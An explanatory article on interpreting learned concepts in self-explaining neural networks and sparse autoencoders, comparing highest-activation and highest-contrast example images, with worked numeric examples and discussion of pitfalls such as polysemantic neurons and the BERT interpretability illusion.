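# Highest-activation and highest-contrast images as two ways to show what a learned concept means

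## Learned concepts and why they need example images

A learned concept is a number that an image-recognition network computes from every image. The network learns to compute it during training, without a human label for it. To name the concept, researchers can look for what its example images have in common. They can use highest-activation images, where the number is highest, or highest-contrast images, where the number is high while the network's other concepts stay low. The two methods can select different images and so suggest different names for the same concept.

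An ordinary image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a label, such as "7" for a scanned digit. In between, it computes thousands or millions of numbers, and a person who inspects them learns little about why the network produced that label. Some researchers therefore build the classifier in two stages. The first stage reduces the image to a short list of numbers, and the second combines them into a prediction. If each number measured something that people recognise, such as a loop or a vertical stroke, a person could read the list to see what each prediction was based on.

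In concept bottleneck models, people choose the concepts before training starts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast these with methods that learn the concepts during training, so that nobody needs to know in advance which ones will be useful. These methods save the work of labelling, which matters in fields such as medicine where only experts can do it, but the concepts they learn have no names.

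### How a self-explaining neural network predicts

The self-explaining neural network (SENN) is one of the models trained without concept labels. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) builds it up from linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. The paper gives three reasons why people can follow a linear model: its inputs are measurements with a known meaning, each coefficient gives the size and direction of one input's effect, and the effects add up. The SENN loosens this model but is designed to keep those properties. Its coefficients can differ from one image to the next, and its inputs are concepts instead of raw pixels.

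For an image x, the computation runs as follows. A neural network called the encoder, written h(x), turns the image into k numbers, where k is small. The i-th number, h_i(x), is the activation of concept i. A second network, the parametrizer, takes the same image and produces a relevance score θ_i(x) for each concept, which is the weight that the activation will carry. The prediction is the sum of the products:

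f(x) = Σ θ_i(x) h_i(x)

When there are several possible labels, each concept has a relevance score for each one. A SENN with k concepts that sorts digits into ten classes computes 10k relevance scores for every image. For each class, it multiplies each concept's activation by its relevance score and adds up the products, then chooses the class with the largest sum. The definition of a SENN also permits some other ways of combining the products, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the plain sum in their experiments. The explanation of a prediction is a list that pairs each concept's activation with its relevance score.

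The model also has a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the original image from the k activations. It is used for training but not for prediction.

The parametrizer provides most of the model's capacity to fit complicated data. So while example images can show what drives h_i(x), how the model uses concept i depends on θ_i(x), which changes from image to image.

### One prediction by hand

Suppose a SENN has three concepts and must decide whether a digit is a 7 or a 2. The numbers below are invented.

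| Concept | Activation | Relevance to "7" | Contribution to "7" | Relevance to "2" | Contribution to "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | 0.5 | | 1.0 |

The model answers "2", which scores 1.0 against 0.5 for "7". Concept 3 lowers the score for "7" by 2.0 because its activation is negative, even though it has the largest relevance score for "7". A reader who saw only the relevance scores would mistake it for the best evidence that the digit is a 7. For "2", the concept's relevance and activation are both negative, so their product raises the score. If the activation of concept 3 rose from −1.0 to 1.0 and nothing else changed, the scores would be 4.5 for "7" and −2.0 for "2", and the model would answer "7".

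The contribution of a concept is the product θ_i(x) h_i(x), so neither factor is enough to determine it alone. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a review by a student who rebuilt the model with Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov, includes the same warning in a footnote. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe an activation as the degree to which a feature is present, which makes negative activations hard to interpret. A value of −1.0 might mean that the feature is absent or that some opposite feature is present, and the formula is compatible with both.

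### What each term of the loss does

Training adjusts the encoder, the parametrizer and the decoder together so as to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

Here y is the correct label and x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction of the image. The constants λ and ξ weight the second and third terms.

The first term, L_y, is the usual classification loss, which is large when the model gives the wrong label or gives the right one with little confidence.

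The second term, L_θ, keeps the relevance scores stable. Without it, the parametrizer could produce wildly different scores for two nearly identical images, and the model would be about as opaque as any other deep network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted the scores to behave, in the neighbourhood of each image, like the fixed coefficients of a linear model. If they really were fixed, the chain rule would give the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels as θ(x)ᵀ J(x), where J(x) is the Jacobian of the encoder, a table of how fast each activation changes with each pixel. The penalty is the distance between the actual gradient and this ideal one:

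L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

When the prediction is a plain sum, the product rule shows that the subtraction leaves the activations multiplied by the rates at which the relevance scores change. The penalty is therefore zero wherever the relevance scores are constant.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this stability reduced accuracy only slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report 99.11% on test images with λ = 0 and 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest setting they tried. The student team saw accuracy fall considerably more as λ grew. The Jacobians also take a lot of computation. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) describes training with them as infeasible with the time and hardware available.

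The third term, L_h, compares the image with its reconstruction. An encoder and decoder trained this way form an autoencoder. The decoder receives only the k activations, so it can reconstruct the image well only if those few numbers retain much of the information in the image.

Descriptions of the loss differ in how they treat sparsity, a preference for few active concepts per image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that they enforce sparsity, and they call ξ a "sparsity strength parameter", but their formula has no separate sparsity term. The formula in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) also lacks one. The student team split L_h into a reconstruction part and a sparsity part. The amount of sparsity matters when interpreting a concept because it affects how many concepts are active on the same image.

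### Fidelity, diversity and grounding

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for learned concepts. Fidelity means that the activations should preserve the relevant information in the image, and the autoencoder is their means to it. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to represent any one image. They pursue it through sparsity. Grounding means that a person should be able to understand each concept immediately, and for this they rely on prototype images: images that they show to the reader to represent a concept. (Some other models use the word "prototype" for reference points that the network learns and compares with each new image. A SENN's prototype images have no role in its predictions.)

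None of these methods guarantees the property it is meant to produce. The student review points out that sparsity limits how many concepts are active on an image but does not prevent two concepts from overlapping, and that a single concept may mix thickness with roundness. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post that proposes a variant of the model, raises a problem with fidelity too: an autoencoder may fill its code with details that help redraw the image but are useless for classifying it, such as the slant of someone's handwriting.

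Unlike the other two, grounding has no term in the loss. The loss depends on labels, gradients and reconstructions, so it doesn't reward a concept for matching a word that people use. It doesn't even determine the direction of a concept's scale. If the encoder of a trained SENN can output negative numbers, we can reverse the sign of one concept's activation and relevance scores on every image, and adjust the decoder to undo the change. The predictions, reconstructions and loss all stay the same. But the images that had the highest activation now have the lowest, so a reader who looks only at the top of the scale will see different images.

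Researchers therefore have to check after training whether a learned concept corresponds to anything with a name. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) notes that learned concepts align with human ones by design when people supply the labels, but that achieving this alignment without labels is a major challenge. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, similarly reports that concepts medical models learn without supervision are often abstract and hard to put into words.

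A learned concept may not have an obvious name. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) trained a SENN with five concepts on MNIST and correlated the relevance of each concept with the relevance of features that people had defined. One concept correlated with vertical lines (0.71), another with horizontal lines (0.71) and a third with loops (0.57). The other two had no correlation stronger than about 0.3 in either direction. They may represent features that the researchers hadn't defined, or something that has no short name. Five concepts from one network give only a rough idea of how often a name is available, and handwritten digits are very simple images.

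### Three routes to a meaning

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list three ways to ground a concept once the network has learned it:

1. Show the few images in a dataset that activate the concept most.
2. Construct a synthetic image that activates the concept and does not activate the others, by searching for the input that maximises its activation minus the sum of all the other activations.
3. Inspect the learned weights, for instance the filters of a convolutional encoder, which are small patterns that the network compares with each patch of the image.

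The SENN paper bases all its interpretations of learned concepts on highest-activation images and leaves two other methods for future work.

Readings of the concepts are tentative. For MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that their Concept 3 "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes", which occur mostly in 7s, and that Concept 4 consists largely of stylised 2s. The student reviewer, discussing the same kind of explanation, describes Concept 3 as a horizontal dash and a diagonal stroke, and adds that such explanations take some imagination. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found concepts with conspicuous colours and patterns, including one with stripes and vertical lines. Interpreting these concepts helped explain why the network had labelled a deer as a ship, because the explanation suggested that the blue background had caused the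 mistake.

### Polysemantic concepts and sparse autoencoders

All three routes rely on the assumption that a learned concept has one meaning. A polysemantic concept is one that responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a single neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and argues that no subtle common feature connects the three. Any one-phrase name for such a concept is wrong, or at best incomplete, whichever images the reader consults.

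A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds its input from a code in which few entries are active at once. Peng and colleagues explain that the code can be longer than the input because training restricts the number of active entries, either by penalising the sum of the activations' absolute values or by setting all but the K largest to zero. Researchers commonly apply sparse autoencoders to the internal activations of a trained network, hoping to separate concepts that share a neuron.

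The separation is partial. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that applying sparse autoencoders to a model reduced the overlap between concepts but did not eliminate polysemantic neurons. Like a SENN's concepts, the new entries have no names, and people usually interpret them by looking at the images with the highest activation. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which a vision-language model, a system that handles both pictures and text, receives those images and writes the description instead of a person.

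## Choosing the images with the highest activation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola represent concept i by the set

Xⁱ = argmax Σ h_i(x)

Xⁱ consists of the l images in a dataset X with the highest activations of concept i, where l is a small number. The sum runs over the images x in a candidate set, and the maximum is over all candidate sets of l images from X.

Nobody has to search through all the possible sets. Each image adds its own activation to the total regardless of which other images are in the set, so replacing a member with an image of higher activation always increases the total. The best set is the top of a ranking, and the procedure is short:

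1. Run every image in the dataset through the trained encoder and record h_i(x).
2. Sort the images by that number, highest first.
3. Keep the first l.

Only the order of the activations matters, so doubling them all would not change which images are selected. Labels and relevance scores have no effect, so a concept's top images may be ones on which the model gives it almost no weight. The activations of other concepts have no effect either, whereas the contrast score subtracts them. Variety does not increase the sum, so ten nearly identical 7s make up the whole set if they have the ten highest activations.

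*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this rule. The researchers ranked all the patches of their test images by each feature's activation and kept the top 50, together with the full aircraft images they came from. They also ranked the features by the mean activation of their top 50 patches and inspected the first 100. They then picked eight that they could interpret, including features for landing gear, fuselage windows and biplane struts. These eight are examples of what the method can find, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds, because the researchers chose them for being interpretable.

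### What the SENN images showed

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used only a few concepts in their published MNIST example, so that the model had to sort digits into broad types. The model classified 99.03% of test images correctly. They printed a grid of prototype images for each concept beside the explanations of two predictions. Concept 3, whose prototypes are mostly 7s with diagonal strokes, strongly supported both predictions. Concept 4, with its stylised 2s, mattered for the second prediction and counted against the first.

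The prototypes alone don't show whether Concept 3 means "diagonal stroke" or "7". The explanations help a little, because the concept also contributes to the prediction for the first of the two digits, which is a 9. Concept 4 looks more like a class label than a part of a digit.

On CIFAR-10, where the model's accuracy was 78.56%, the published interpretations of the concepts describe colours and patterns such as stripes rather than objects. This may be partly because the encoder had only two convolutional layers before its output layer, the same as for MNIST, while the parametrizer had five convolutional layers followed by several other layers.

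Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola assessed the clarity of these explanations qualitatively, by presenting examples. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, written by a student team, reports that in the team's own version of the model, explanations that made sense were hard to find and unrepresentative of the rest. It does not call the original results invalid, since many factors influence such an experiment.

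### How the dataset, the set size and the sign matter

Suppose that a concept has these activations on ten digits. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| 7, long stem | 3.1 |
| 7, slanted | 2.9 |
| 7, crossed | 2.8 |
| 2, straight neck | 2.2 |
| 9, slanting tail | 2.0 |
| 1, slanted | 1.9 |
| 3, upright | 0.1 |
| 0, narrow | −2.4 |
| 0, wide | −2.7 |
| 0, tilted | −3.0 |

With l = 3, a reader sees three 7s and will probably name the concept "7". With l = 6, the set also includes a 2, a 9 and a 1, and "diagonal stroke" becomes the better name. A larger l shows more variety, but it also adds images with lower activation. With l = 7, the set would include the upright 3, on which the concept has almost no activation.

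The dataset has a similar effect. If it had no 7s, the top three images would be the 2, the 9 and the 1, and the reader would immediately name the concept "diagonal stroke". If training had happened to give the concept the opposite sign, which the loss permits, the top three would be 0s and the reader might name it "roundness".

A dataset may also contain nothing that activates a concept. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied sparse autoencoders trained on language models, so their examples are passages of text rather than images. For one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, they recorded activations over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never activated. With a different text collection, closer to the autoencoder's training data, the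 share fell to 1%. If a feature never activates, all passages tie at zero, so ranking them can't show which ones best represent the feature.

### The objection that the top is an arbitrary choice

The student review calls it "quite arbitrary" to show only the images that maximise a concept's activation. One could equally well show the images that minimise it, or choose them in some other way, and readers would then interpret the same concept differently. In the table above, the bottom three images suggest roundness and the top three suggest 7s, although the encoder is the same. The students' alternative was latent traversals, rows of decoded images in which one concept's value changes step by step.

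The best argument for choosing the images with the highest activation is that the concept responds most strongly to them. If an activation measures the degree to which a feature is present, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe it, then these images are the feature's clearest instances. The prediction formula partly supports this, because for any given relevance score, a larger activation changes the prediction more.

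But a large negative activation changes the prediction just as much. The reply is a good reason to choose images from the ends of the scale rather than the middle, but it favours the top over the bottom only when the encoder has no strongly negative outputs. A SENN's encoder may have them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type of sparse autoencoder in which the last step of the encoder replaces every negative number with zero, and typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any input. Almost all inputs then tie at zero for a given feature, so its lowest-activation images are uninformative and the students' objection mostly doesn't apply. For a SENN with signed activations, the simplest answer to the objection is to show images from both ends.

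### What the top images leave out

Even when the highest activations are the right ones to examine, a few images show little about what lower activations mean. Thousands of images may activate a concept moderately, and the model uses those activations in its predictions too. If the concept responds most to 7s and somewhat less to any slanted stroke, a small set of highest-activation images shows only the 7s.

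The omission can be worse for a polysemantic concept. *Zoom In* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If cat faces activate it slightly more than cars do, the ten images with the highest activation in a large dataset could all show cat faces. The reader would see a consistent set and confidently choose a name that leaves out the cars. A set that included three cars would be more informative, even though it would look less consistent.

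Looking at one concept at a time also hides how the network divides a subject between concepts. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of sparse autoencoder features that split a single concept arbitrarily, for example when each responds to a different haphazard set of mathematical terms. Each feature's examples look coherent on their own, so people can see the arbitrary split only by comparing the two features.

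A common way to evaluate a concept's name is to show raters the highest-activation images and ask whether the name fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the name. Asking more people to look at the same images doesn't change that. If a concept responds only to dogs, the name "animal" fits every top image and gets a perfect score, even though pictures of horses don't activate the concept.

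### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the interpretation of a neuron can depend on the dataset. They studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest activation in each source.

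Neuron 221 is one example. Its top sentences from Quora are questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences are about historical events and begin with a date. In the novels, they describe characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list on its own seems to show what the neuron means, but each suggests a different meaning.

To find out how common this was, two researchers annotated each set of ten sentences without knowing which were top sentences and which were random.

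| What the researchers annotated | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sets of sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A random direction is a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

The top sentences for random mixtures of neurons (random directions) had a pattern about as often as those for real neurons. We wouldn't expect a random mixture to have a meaning of its own, so a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that the network has learned a concept in that neuron or direction.

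Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. A list drawn from one source therefore samples only a small part of what a neuron responds to. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the top sentences in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours that resemble each other, whatever the direction encodes. The researchers' measure of this neighbourhood effect was higher for neurons with a pattern than for those without one (0.026 against 0.010). Third, people see patterns too readily, and some more than others. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another recorded 40 in 25.

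Unusual sentences also took a disproportionate share of the top places. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of those places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric ranked in the top ten for 56 neurons. Similarly, one odd image might appear among the prototypes of several concepts. Outliers didn't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

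Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. A mixed dataset offers some of the same protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its top examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller text collections, and each set of examples came from at least two of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still arise if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. The BERT study left images for future work, so its percentages don't carry over to a SENN, but the first two explanations could apply to any encoder that places similar inputs close together and any dataset that covers a narrow range of them.

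### Top examples of sparse autoencoder features

This problem should affect sparse autoencoders less if their features have fewer meanings than neurons do. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from top examples with descriptions written from a wider selection. A language model read 40 short passages that activated a feature and wrote a description. In a test called detection, a second model received the description and decided which of 200 new passages activated the feature. Half of them did, with ten passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. In a related test, called fuzzing, the second model judged whether the words marked in each passage were the ones that activated the feature.

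| How the researchers chose the 40 passages | Median detection score | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations only | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random activating passages | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Random description, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Using only top examples lowered average scores only slightly, and it gave the best results on a third test, which compares numerical representations of the description and the passages. The differences were clearer at specific levels of activation. Descriptions from top examples were better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that activated it weakly.

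For individual features, either way of choosing passages could produce a much better description than the other. One feature's top passages were about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, while passages from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description based on the whole range scored 0.93 on detection, and the one based on the top passages scored 0.74. Another feature's top passages were plainly about food and leftovers, and the resulting description scored 0.89. Given passages from the whole range, the model wrote about prepositions and articles, and that description scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

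*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the scores themselves. The study scored the same features from two language models while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description and the wording of the description. It measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, on a scale where values below 0.5 count as poor. For detection, the steadiest of the four tests, the values were 0.15 and 0.41 when the text collection changed, and 0.18 and 0.07 when only the draw of examples changed.

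A feature can legitimately score differently on encyclopaedia articles and on computer code, because it may respond to only one of them. That can't explain why scores also shifted between two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a single score from one dataset and one draw is poor evidence that a reading of a particular feature is right. The descriptions remained similar by automatic measures even when the scores moved, so they did not find neuron 221 again in a sparse autoencoder.

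### Showing more than the top

The simplest remedy is to take examples from several levels of the ranking. A reader could look at the ten images with the highest activation, then a few from each lower part of the range, with the activation printed beside every image. The name chosen from the top images probably holds if the meaning stays the same and only becomes fainter, but not if cats give way to cars halfway down. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a version of this for words, dividing each neuron's activation range into fifths and checking whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed within a single source, but only 1.9% passed in all four.

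Examples have to be chosen by their activations, because most concepts are rare and a small random sample of the whole dataset may contain no instance of them. Readers don't need very many examples. When Paulo and colleagues varied the number of passages, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with ten to 0.74 with forty, and sixty brought no further gain.

As the food feature shows, mixing strong and weak examples can obscure a pattern that is obvious in the strongest ones. Separating the examples by activation level avoids this. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method for image models, Clustered Compositional Explanations, that divides a neuron's activation range into five parts and produces a separate explanation for each.

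Showing several examples also helps when a single image is ambiguous. Some classifiers compare parts of a new image with reference points learned in training, and display one training patch for each point. From one patch, a reader can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the texture matters. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces each reference point with a ball in the network's internal space. All patches inside the ball receive the same maximum score, and patches outside it score higher the closer they are to the centre. The display shows the training patches inside the ball, so nobody has to choose l.

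The size of the ball partly replaces l. In one bird classifier with 202 balls, an initial radius of 4.0 left only 61 with any patches to show, and accuracy was 81.5% after removing the empty balls. An initial radius of 4.5 left 188 with patches and gave an accuracy of 85.2%. Ma and colleagues warn that balls that are too large collect patches with unrelated meanings.

The extra patches can change what a concept appears to mean. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, a single patch suggested that the reference point represented a red throat. The new model's several patches suggested a grey head and its transition to the body, with a throat that could be red or grey. Ma and colleagues also asked people to guess, from the patches alone, which of two bird species the model had predicted. People who saw several patches per reference point were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for people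 who saw one, which is indistinguishable from guessing. However, the two groups saw explanations from differently trained networks, so the number of patches may not account for all of the improvement.

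## Choosing the images with the highest contrast

A larger highest-activation set shows more of what a concept responds to, but it does not separate the concept from others that are active on the same images. The contrast score attempts this by subtracting the other activations:

c_i(x) = h_i(x) − Σ_{j≠i} h_j(x)

The sum includes every concept except i. If an image activates three concepts at 5, 1 and 2, its contrast score for the first is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2.

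Let S(x) be the sum of all the activations, including that of concept i. The other activations then add up to S(x) − h_i(x), and the score becomes

c_i(x) = 2h_i(x) − S(x)

S(x) is the same for every concept, so the contrast scores of concepts i and j on an image x differ by 2(h_i(x) − h_j(x)). The concept with the highest activation on an image therefore also has the highest contrast. However, the subtraction can change the order of the images for a single concept.

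Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the formula only for making synthetic images, which they left for future work. Sorting existing images by this score is an adaptation of their proposal. It follows the highest-activation rule but replaces h_i(x) with c_i(x). The l images with the largest scores form the highest-contrast set.

The two procedures maximise the same quantity over different sets of images. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) makes this distinction for ordinary activations, which can be maximised over either a set of natural images or all possible inputs.

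### Building an image by gradient ascent

The synthetic version starts from an image, often random noise, and improves it in small steps while the network's weights stay fixed. At each step, the computer works out how the contrast score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the score:

x ← x + η ∇c_i(x)

Here ∇c_i(x) is the gradient, the list of those rates of change, and η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same rule for the activation of a single unit. The procedure can stop at an image that no small change would improve, even if a very different image would score higher. The researcher also has to choose the step size and when to stop.

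A two-pixel image shows how the subtraction changes the direction of the search. Suppose the pixels have brightness a and b, and the encoder computes h₁ = 2a + b and h₂ = 3b. The contrast score for concept 1 is then 2a − 2b. The table gives the result of one step of size 0.1 from the same starting image.

| | a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Contrast for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
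| After a step that raises h₁ | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| After a step that raises the contrast | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If brightness can range from 0 to 1, the search for high activation sets both pixels to 1, which gives both concepts an activation of 3. The search for high contrast sets a = 1 and b = 0, which gives concept 1 an activation of 2 and concept 2 an activation of 0. The second image isolates concept 1 but leaves out pixel b, which concept 1 also responds to.

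The same thing happens in real classifiers. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that an image built to activate the "hartebeest" output is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The impala output may even be higher. Such an image may not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend searching for selective stimuli, images that activate one unit and not the others in its layer.

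Without further restrictions, gradient ascent often produces fine noise that activates a unit strongly but looks meaningless to people, and subtraction does not solve this problem. Researchers counter it with a prior, a preference for images that look natural. One method subtracts a penalty R(x) from the score, which for a contrast image would mean maximising c_i(x) − R(x). The penalty might measure how much neighbouring pixels differ, so that smooth images score higher. Other methods blur the image slightly at every step, or shift and rotate it so that only patterns that survive small movements remain. *DORA* (2022) describes a method that also adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which reduces the noise.

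Even with these restrictions, the results can be hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues describe images made to activate a "bell pepper" output that show several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. The network may have learned only local features such as shiny green skin. The optimisation may also have produced the scattered pieces, since adding patches of skin is an easy way to raise the activation.

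A stronger prior comes from a generator, a second network trained to turn a short code into a realistic image. The search then adjusts the code rather than the pixels. The resulting images have more natural colours and shapes but vary little. The generator also determines part of their appearance, so a realistic detail may not be something the concept responds to.

### Sorting a dataset by contrast

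Sorting needs no gradients or prior, and it returns real images, which people can recognise. The encoder outputs all k activations for every image, so a researcher who has saved them for the highest-activation ranking can compute the contrast scores with a little arithmetic.

The ranking can only return images that are in the dataset. Suppose the first concept responds to wheels, the second responds to car windows, and every vehicle in the dataset has both. No image isolates the wheel concept, but the procedure still returns l images, perhaps of cars photographed from an angle that hides some of the glass. If the best of them has activations (4, 3, 1), its contrast for the first concept is 0. Printing the activations beside the images would show readers that none of them isolates the concept.

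Gradient ascent could find an input with activations (6, 0, 0), perhaps a wheel on a plain background. If the best synthetic score is much higher than the best score in the dataset, the dataset may lack an ordinary image that would score well, or the search may have produced an unrealistic image. A person can sometimes tell which by looking at the synthetic image.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that gradient ascent can work without the training images, which may not be available, and gives researchers more control over what the generated images contain than sorting a dataset does. But it makes one image at a time, and searches from different random starting points often converge on similar results, whereas sorting provides as many images as the reader wants.

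### What a high score means

The contrast score measures how much a concept is active on its own. When no activation is negative, an image's contrast for concept i is never greater than its activation for that concept, and the two are equal only when every other concept has zero activation. In this case, the contrast is positive only if concept i accounts for more than half of the total activation, so at most one concept can have positive contrast on any one image.

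An image with activations (3, 0, 0) scores 3 for concept 1, while an image with activations (8, 5, 2) scores 1. The first image is a more selective example of the concept, even though the second activates it far more strongly. When two images are equally selective, the one with the stronger activation scores higher, so (5, 0, 0) ranks above (3, 0, 0).

The contrast score accounts for both how strongly an image activates concept i and how weakly it activates the others, and one more unit of concept i offsets one more unit of any other concept. Using the share h_i(x)/S(x) instead would remove strength from the score, so an image with activations (0.1, 0, 0) would get a perfect score of 1 even though it barely activates the concept.

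High-contrast images can resolve an ambiguity that high-activation images leave open. Nguyen and colleagues observe that when a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, a reader can't tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. If another of the network's concepts responds to branches, the contrast score favours images of birds without branches. Otherwise, branches add nothing to the subtracted sum and the ambiguity remains. A high score therefore means that the network's other concepts respond weakly to the image, which may still contain more than one thing.

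### Negative activations

These properties depend on the activations being zero or positive, which a SENN doesn't guarantee. The image encoders in the paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola end in a layer of weighted sums, and the published architecture lists no function after it to remove negative numbers.

Suppose one image has activations (1, −6, −4) and another has (5, 0, 0). For concept 1, the first image scores 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 and the second scores 5. The first scores higher although it barely activates concept 1, because subtracting a negative number adds to the score. If all three concepts have a relevance score of 1 for some class, the first image's concepts contribute 1, −6 and −4 to it, so concept 1 has the smallest effect. Even an image with activations (−1, −6, −4) would score 9, more than the image with (5, 0, 0).

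The result also depends on the arbitrary sign that training gives each concept. If concept 2 had the opposite sign, the first image's activations would be (1, 6, −4) and its contrast for concept 1 would be −1 instead of 11. The highest-activation ranking for concept 1 would not change.

As an illustration of a remedy, a researcher could clip the other activations, replacing negative values with zero before subtracting them:

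h_i(x) − Σ_{j≠i} max(0, h_j(x))

With clipping, the two images score 1 and 5, which puts them in a sensible order. Clipping also stops gradient ascent from raising the score by pushing the other concepts further below zero.

Clipping has been suggested before for a related problem. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) discusses ranking images by the total activation of a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Because negative activations in one part can cancel positive ones in another, the paper suggests keeping only the positive values. This total covers the neurons of a single channel and does not involve competition between concepts.

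The drawback of clipping is that it treats a strongly negative concept as inactive. Images with activations (5, 0, 0) and (5, −6, −4) both score 5, even though the second activates two other concepts in the negative direction and the model may use them heavily. The clipped score also still depends on each concept's arbitrary sign. If concept 2 changes from −6 to 6, the score falls by 6.

Subtracting absolute values, h_i(x) − Σ_{j≠i} |h_j(x)|, solves both problems. This formula is also an illustration, although *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* similarly counts strong negative values as activity when it summarises a channel by the sum of its squared activations. The image with activations (5, −6, −4) now scores −5, whatever signs concepts 2 and 3 acquired in training. But if a negative value means that a feature is absent, this formula penalises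 an image of a diagonal stroke for lacking a loop or a horizontal bar, even though an isolated example of the stroke should lack both.

### Concepts on different scales

If one concept has much larger activations than another, it can largely determine the other's contrast scores. Suppose a network has two concepts, with activations of (5, 20) on image A and (0.5, 2) on image B. For concept 1, A scores 5 − 20 = −15 and B scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. B ranks higher because concept 2 has a lower activation on it, even though concept 1 is almost absent. If most images follow this pattern, the highest-contrast set for concept 1 mainly shows what concept 2 does not respond to.

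The difference in scale may mean nothing. If we multiplied every activation of concept 2 by ten, divided its relevance scores by ten and adjusted the decoder to match, neither the predictions nor the SENN loss in the original paper would change. Multiplying every concept's activations by ten would not change the contrast rankings, but multiplying only one concept's activations can reorder the images for all the others.

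Standardising the concepts puts them on a common scale, usually by subtracting each concept's average activation over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its activation varies from image to image. Only the division affects the contrast ranking, because subtracting the averages shifts every image's score by the same amount. If the standard deviations in the example are 1 for concept 1 and 20 for concept 2, division gives A a score of 5 − 1 = 4 and B a score of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so A now ranks first.

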